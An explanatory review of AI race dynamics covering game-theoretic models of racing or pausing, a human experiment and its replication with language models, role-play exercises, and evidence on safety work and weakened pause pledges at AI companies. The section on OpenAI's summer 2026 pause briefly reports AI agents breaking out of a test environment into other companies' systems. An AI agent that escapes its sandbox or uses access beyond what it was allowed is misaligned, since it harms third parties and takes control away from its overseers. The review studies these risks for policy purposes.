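Critics of a ban on developing superintelligence often say that no state would comply if its rival might not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a model of two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, but it is less likely to. The winner's system has a 15% chance of escaping control if the winner raced and no chance if it paused.

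A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, and a safe victory for its rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs every state C, which can be larger than 1. A further number, σ (sigma), measures how uncertain the race is. For two equally capable states, a joint pause is stable if

C ≥ (W/0.3)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

A state pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.3)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1

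| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, the states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even without that trust. As in the earlier race models, restraint becomes easier if the winner gains less or the race is more uncertain.

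Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. In one example, the winner takes everything, with σ at 0.1, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the other state races because that is its only real chance of winning. If C is higher, both pause.

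A loss of 1.6 does not seem high for a disaster that could include human extinction. But the model makes pausing attractive by assuming that it removes all the danger. If pausing left a 5% risk and racing gave the same advantage as before, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to 2.7.

Governments also have to believe the danger is real. Roussel and colleagues think this is becoming more likely, citing opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes several governments founded afterwards. This is evidence of concern, but a state can found an institute without slowing down. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

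### Racing towards a shared disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model by David Tan of Macquarie University, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Two rivals can deploy a powerful AI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, π (pi) the chance that the system is safe, D the damage to each side if it is not, and I the leader's cost of deployment. The payoffs are:

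leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The leader does better than the follower by πV − I, which doesn't depend on the damage D. For example, if the prize V is worth 100, the damage D is 500, the cost I is 10 and the probability π that the system is safe is 80%, the leader expects −30 and the follower expects −100. Each would rather lead, even though the leader expects a loss. If the damage doubles to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, but leading is still better by 70.

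Tan calls the range of prizes for which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With damage of 500, it covers prizes worth between 12.5 and 137.5. With damage of 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore deters no one and widens the region. Tan concludes that smaller disasters along the way would not slow the race either.

### Why the models disagree

Tan's numbers produce a stag hunt if we add the possibility that nobody deploys and value that outcome at 0. With damage of 500, a developer whose rival is waiting gets −30 by deploying and 0 by waiting, so it waits. If the rival is about to deploy, the developer still does better by deploying, which gets it −30 instead of −100. The size of the disaster now matters again, because doubling the damage makes deploying against a waiting rival much worse but leaves the value of both waiting at 0.

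Tan's model leaves out voluntary restraint because it describes a race already under way, in which the rival will speed up whatever happens. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

The hopeful models all assume that joint restraint can last long enough to make people safer. In Carlsmith's example, restraint lowers the risk of extinction to 10%. If it lowered the risk only to 35%, the shared outcome would be worth 0.49 to you instead of 0.675, and you would do better to rush alone. A pause without progress on safety could fail to lower the risk enough to make restraint worthwhile.

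Real developers could move from one kind of game to the other. While superintelligence is still some years away, a developer that sees its rival speed up has time to respond, so it doesn't lose everything by waiting. If the rival is days from deploying, the choice is much closer to Tan's. Restraint also seems easier to establish early, because the leader gives up on pacing once it is too far above the safety threshold, but early on there is the least evidence of danger to persuade anyone.

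### What makes restraint break down

One party that doesn't believe in the danger can be enough to cause a race. Suppose your rival in Carlsmith's example sees no risk of extinction and gives itself a 60% chance of arriving first. It values a race at 0.80 and a shared outcome at 0.75, so it would refuse even an agreement that everybody was sure to keep. Your best reply is then to rush as well, because that gives you a payoff of 0.32 instead of 0.20, even though you think extinction is more likely than not. Carlsmith notes that a party like this rival is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't regard a race as the worse outcome.

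Merely suspecting that a rival will never stop, whatever the danger, can also prevent restraint, as Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin*. In one of their examples, continued racing leads to a catastrophe after one year on average, and a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster strikes. Between 9% and 17%, they might either stop at once or never stop. Above 17%, endless racing between two rational firms becomes less likely as that chance rises. These thresholds are low because the race is so deadly, and they would be higher if the hazard were lower.

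When trust is limited, faster news of a rival's decision to stop can prevent a joint halt. At about 8% trust in the same example, two rational firms could stop together if the news took more than 2.3 years on average. If it arrives somewhat sooner, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so a joint halt is no longer possible. Stopping first in the hope that the rival will follow is worthwhile only when the news takes less than about seven months.

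Developers may also misjudge the risk of their own projects. In Carlsmith's example, you hold back against a patient rival because you think rushing alone carries a 50% risk of extinction. If you put that risk at 30%, rushing would seem to be worth 0.70, more than the 0.675 from holding back. You could then start the race even though you believed the risk was very serious by most standards.

It is especially harmful when each developer thinks its own system is the safest, though at most one can be right. Tan calls the resulting extra incentive to deploy first the "saviour premium". Suppose you think your system is 80% likely to be safe and your rival's only 70%. If a disaster would be a loss of 500 to you, going first is worth an extra 50, because you believe it lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid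 of a catastrophe may be the most eager to get ahead.

Finally, rivals may misjudge each other's progress or intentions. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In 2024, however, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people in every area.

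There is also some evidence that China would not hold back. The head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this to argue against a unilateral moratorium. But a company's investment plan is weak evidence of whether its government would reject a joint halt. If the two countries are in a stag hunt and the United States rushes because it wrongly assumes that China will, it gets 0.50 instead of 0.675 in Carlsmith's example. China would then have good reason to rush too, which would leave both with 0.35.

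## Do people in experiments race as the theory predicts?

In models of a race, each developer works out which choice serves it best and then makes it. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless than that, and they may react to what a rival has just done. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports one of the few direct tests, in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had several hundred people race each other in pairs for money.

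### The game

Domingos and Han recruited the players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player ran an imaginary company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

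Unsafe development also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The player in front at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared them if they finished level. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which made it nine rounds long on average. Players didn't know which round would be the last, so they couldn't save an Unsafe move for it.

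Choosing Unsafe raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback at the end and lose all its earnings from the race. That chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser did not face this risk and kept what it had earned in the rounds.

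### What a calculating player would do

Suppose players had to choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. Their average earnings in points would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, each player does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, because each player does best by matching the other's choice. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 51%, so none of the three groups played one.

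Real players could mix Safe and Unsafe moves, so a player who always chose Safe would be easy to exploit. A rival could choose Unsafe just once and win the whole prize by half a step. In a nine-round race at 60%, that one move would carry a risk of less than 7% and raise the rival's expected earnings from 59 points to about 103.

Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these, always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium. At 10% and 60%, both players choose Unsafe throughout in every equilibrium. At 90%, in the only equilibrium, both players start with Safe and copy each other, so they stay Safe.

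They also simulated a population in which players tend to adopt strategies that earn more. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues reconstructed this simulation in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) before testing language models in the same game. At the simulation's main settings, players choose Unsafe 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%.

### What people did

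From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The large drop that the simulation predicted between 60% and 90% did not happen. People chose Unsafe far less often than predicted in the 60% group and far more often than predicted in the 90% group.

Domingos and Han preregistered two main questions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. With a sample this size, they would probably have detected a large effect but could have missed a small one.

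The experiment also tested whether people who like risk choose Unsafe more often. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players' choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

Domingos and Han added the 10% group after their first results did not match their model, because a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often than the others, by a small to moderate amount. But they played months later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

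### Did players copy their rivals?

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They had not predicted these patterns, so the findings are more likely to be due to chance or the choice of statistical model.

In the clearest pattern, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this raises the rate to about 65%. Players who opened with an Unsafe move also chose Unsafe more often later, but this link was weaker (0.217) and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

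The effect of being ahead is much less certain. In the table, a positive coefficient means more Unsafe choices. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real association, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Regression | Rival's last move was Unsafe | Each step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Simple, with the player's opening move | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
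| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With interactions and the opening move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The regressions with interactions let the effect of being ahead depend on what both players did in the previous round. Their figures in the last column apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficient in the fourth row changes from −0.296 to about +0.17, so being further ahead goes with more Unsafe choices. Whether falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, therefore depends on the situation and on which regression one prefers.

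The evidence for copying is stronger, but it also weakens in the preregistered model. That model includes a term for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play, which may capture some of the effect of real copying, since two players who copy each other end up behaving alike. Domingos and Han also caution that the regressions show associations, not causes, because each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

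If people do copy their rivals, their behavior fits the stag hunt better than a game in which Unsafe is always the best choice. Copying would also mean that one careless move could lead to others, and that a rival's restraint could encourage more restraint. But most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. Pham and colleagues tried to predict players' moves from the state of the race and scored 54% on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

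### What the game leaves out

Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. To measure that, Domingos and Han would have needed a group that faced the same choices without a rival. People may have chosen Unsafe partly because it paid more in every round.

The game also has no hazard externality, because a setback takes away the winner's earnings and doesn't affect the rival. Selfish players would have more reason to choose Unsafe if others bore part of the loss, but some people might be more careful if their choices could hurt somebody else.

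Because the loser faced no risk of disaster, players in the 90% group had a reason to come second. If one player always chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe once and Unsafe in every later round, the player who had chosen Safe would finish half a step behind. In a nine-round race, that player would keep 16.6 points for certain, while the winner could expect only 11.8. A real developer could not protect itself from a rival's catastrophe by finishing slightly later.

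In the game, safe development only means moving more slowly. Players cannot invest in safety research, so a slower race does not make the technology less dangerous in the next round. They also cannot talk or make agreements. The players were members of the public with an average age of about 28, who could earn a bonus of at most £5 in a session of about 20 minutes. An executive has more time to think and far more at stake, and answers to investors and colleagues. The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a rival in general than of how often a developer would cut safety work.

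### Language models in the same race

Pham, Domingos, Han and colleagues gave the game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The models differed far more from one another than the three groups of people did. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and between 73% and 83% for Google's three models.

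The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time, whatever the risk.

A model can match the human average without behaving like a person. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human figure, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next move, whereas for people that was the best predictor. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, people appeared in every pattern, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two.

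Two of the OpenAI models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady decline in safety that many race models predict as competitors are added. However, this is a poor test of that prediction, because larger groups also had different payoffs and longer instructions, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

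The wording of the instructions mattered more. Pham and colleagues told some models how much the executive they were playing liked risk, using six levels. Moving from the most cautious level to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore make the same model look careful or reckless with one sentence about the executive.

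A model may also make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and updated it after a move only 22%. This model was not one of the seven, and larger models may do better. But unless researchers check, they cannot tell whether a model is responding to the race or to the way they described it.

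### Role-playing exercises

People with some knowledge of AI have played out much richer races in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game developed by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version tested in more than 30 events. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

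Most of these games had 8 to 12 players, in teams representing technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Each turn covered two years. The teams chose up to two policies and divided their research effort between projects, some of them secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice. If a team built the most advanced kind of AI, another roll helped decide whether it was safe.

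Companies raced each other in nearly every game in which research was public. Companies aiming for the most advanced AI usually left safety research until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, a danger that most formal race models leave out. Parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not.

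No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about the risks, and in at least ten games most players worked in AI development or governance. In that respect they were closer to real decision-makers than the players on Prolific.

The designers of the exercises built a race into the game. They gave the teams conditions for victory, made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and arranged for companies to pull ahead unless governments acted early. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore went too far in reporting that the exercises validate the growing alarm about runaway competition. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre where much of the work began, lists making advanced AI and its risks "feel more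 plausible" among the game's purposes, and a game can do that well without showing how likely a race is.

The findings also rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who had helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then co-wrote the paper. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. No comparison group played under different rules. The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and Americans, so the behaviour of the Chinese teams mainly shows how such people imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

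The game's format may partly explain even the refusal to delay. A team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a real developer could use the extra months for safety research. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that those games often ended better, though they thought such pauses were perhaps less realistic than the races.

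## Has competition reduced safety work at AI companies?

Researchers can't directly measure how much safety work competition displaces, because they have no AI industry without rivals to compare with the real one. But they can count papers, staff and computers, and look at what companies did when safety work got in the way. The counts mostly show safety research growing. This is consistent with the race models, which predict that developers do less safety research than they would if they acted together, not that they do less every year.

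### How much of the work goes to safety?

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) separately counted companies' and universities' papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 working full time on it, out of more than 11,000 staff. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed how it divides its computing power.

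| Count | Period | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten conferences (Silva) | 2025 | 6.4% |
| Companies' papers on generative AI (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*) | January 2020 to March 2025 | 20% |
| Staff at four developers (Olson) | Early 2026 | 3.4% |
| Anthropic's computing power for research and development (Anthropic) | 13–20 July 2026 | 6% |

The figures differ partly because researchers define safety differently. Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the reliability of ordinary models in a separate category. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted safety and reliability together, and compared them only with other papers on generative AI. By that broader measure, 14% of universities' papers were about safety, a smaller share than companies had.

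However, companies' papers are a poor guide to their internal work, because companies seldom publish research that would help a rival build a better model. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, of which 10 are on safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety makes up 10% of its work but 40% of its papers. If it then published fewer of its other projects, safety's share of its papers would rise even though the company was doing no more safety research.

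*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. A commenter on the post objected that the relevant measure is safety's share of work on the most advanced language models, and that companies publish little of this work. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because it writes more about its products than it used to.

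Headcounts vary even more. Olson's total includes about 200 people at OpenAI, whereas *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 15. Both could be reasonable, because many people at OpenAI try to stop today's users from getting dangerous instructions, and far fewer study whether future systems will hide their goals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked developers to separate these two kinds of work and say how many technical staff did each. OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams but gave no numbers, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

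Anthropic's 6% is more informative than a count of papers because it comes from inside a company, but it covers only one week. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, it is a share of the computing power for research and development, so it excludes the computers that serve customers. Gan's racing developers give safety 5% of all their computing power, which would be 9% of their research and development computing power.

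Anthropic also decided for itself what to count as safety. The line between safety and capability research is hard to draw. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what they use their chips for, and they need a separate supplement to define capability research. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its data so they can monitor figures like this one. It also expects that its figures would change if developers coordinated on pacing. This suggests that racing affects the figures, but the remark also covers two other sets of measurements, including how much of the research AI does.

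### Growth in safety research and growth in everything else

The number of safety papers in Silva's count rose from about 35 in 2020 to about 1,290 in 2025, while the number of other papers nearly tripled. Safety papers' share of the total rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole safety field, including people who work on policy, grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025.

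Spending on computers has grown much faster than that. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company whose computing power quadruples every year can halve the share it gives safety researchers each year and still double the amount they get.

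Whether a falling share matters depends on the kind of safety work. A team looking for a way to detect hidden goals may need the same number of experiments however many customers the company has. But monitoring AI agents takes more computing power as the number of agents grows, so a fixed amount of monitoring would cover less and less of what they do.

Job advertisements give some idea of where companies are expanding. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research of all kinds made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Competition for customers could explain the shift toward sales, but a company with no rivals would also hire salespeople if it had a new product and few customers. Openings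 also don't show how many people a company already employs in each role.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, then joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

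In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that the team never came close to getting the promised 20%, according to people familiar with it. OpenAI said it was dissolving the team to spread the team's work more widely across its research groups.

OpenAI did not name competition as a reason. Leike's complaint about products may point to it, since companies compete through products, but a monopolist would also want to sell them. Office politics could also explain what happened. In November 2023 Sutskever had voted with other board members to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever, the team's most senior supporter, lost much of his influence.

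Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to computing power it had already secured. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If computing power grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total a year later and about 2% after two years.

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in July 2026. Its safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, is leaving. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The new structure could give safety staff more influence over how the company builds its models, but it could also make it harder for them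 to object to a release, because their manager is also responsible for research progress.

### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a newer model. People familiar with the tests told the newspaper that the testing had become less thorough, and that the company was under pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of its rivals.

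OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Heidecke said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, but one person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. If a later model's dangerous capabilities took as long to appear, a week-long test would miss them, however efficient it was.

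The timing is consistent with a race. A company that released a model every few months could not test each one for six months without delaying releases or letting the tests overlap. A company without rivals would also face this pressure, but could resist it more easily.

Tests before release also come too late for some dangers, because companies use new models internally first. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model widely within the company.

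A later complaint came from David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule and wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. Competition may have encouraged that culture, but so might a founder's optimism or the software industry's habit of releasing a product first and repairing it later.

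### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards a model needs. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

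Here OpenAI itself made its precautions depend on a rival. The clause makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI protects people less by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. This resembles Conitzer's flammable house, where a second candle adds no danger. The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, because a second system that nobody can control may cause a disaster that the first would not have caused.

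A conditional pledge can support restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing with hidden progress. But OpenAI's clause only covers following a careless rival, and doesn't commit the company to matching one that becomes more careful. The clause is evidence of what OpenAI might do, but it doesn't prove that the company has lowered a safeguard.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In 2023 the company had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Time reported that the new policy commits Anthropic to a delay only if its leaders believe both that the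 company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

This is the clearest case of a company citing competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. As in the 2013 race model, the company's caution depends on its lead. If two companies are tied, perhaps neither will think it is leading, and then neither would have to delay.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Money is another possible explanation. The promise cost little in 2023, when no model was near the thresholds. By late 2026 Anthropic's spending on computing was running at close to $40 billion a year, and many of those bills would probably have continued during a pause. (Whether a careful company should stay in the race at all is a separate dispute.)

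The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some of the four companies' new conditions depended on competitors. Its reviewers accused the industry of moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be cautious about the grades, which were C+ at best, but it gives little reason to doubt that the pledges changed.

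Four companies weakened similar pledges, so an explanation that applies to only one of them is less convincing. The companies may have copied each other, as the players in Domingos and Han's experiment seemed to do. They may also have reacted separately to the same facts. All four made their promises before they knew how hard it would be to measure dangerous capabilities, and no law required them to pause.

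### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with the evaluation group METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the three warned the dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts.

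Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what information the researchers shared and whether they had permission. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work.

Even if the researchers are right, competition may not be the cause, because a company without rivals can also put its own interests first. Competition may have contributed in this case by making secrecy more important, but that is only a conjecture. A developer in a close race has more to lose if details of an unreleased model leak, so it may enforce its rules more strictly, including against people who talk to outside evaluators.

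### When OpenAI paused

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest the opposite. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of at least two other companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the pause covered some of OpenAI's most advanced training and that Anthropic saw no need to pause.

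The 20% is an alignment tax of the kind described earlier. A job that used to need 100 chips now needs about 120, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less work. OpenAI accepted this slowdown and stopped some training while at least one close rival carried on, so it did not always put speed first.

But OpenAI had immediate reasons to act. The incident had already harmed other companies and exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, and OpenAI needed to stop its agents from doing the same thing again. Agar expected developers to correct faults like this once they became visible. So the episode is weaker evidence that a company would pause over a danger that researchers suspect but nobody has seen, which is what the control problem may require.

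Some companies have also put more money into safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, has committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, including at least $1 billion in the twelve months from March 2026. The resilience funding covers independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. It is unclear how much will go to the control problem, and the money does not give OpenAI's own safety researchers a larger share of the company's computers.

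Governments have started to require some safety work. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies a year later. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and truly independent audits. Complying with legal requirements doesn't put a company behind rivals that must also meet them.

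### What experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

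One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and use AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of the 24 risks. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. They made one estimate assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and another assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

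| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | With practical precautions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts therefore seem to think precautions would work unusually well against racing. But the survey didn't describe any particular policy, and it asked them to imagine that organisations and governments had already made the effort, when getting rivals to make it is the main difficulty in a race.

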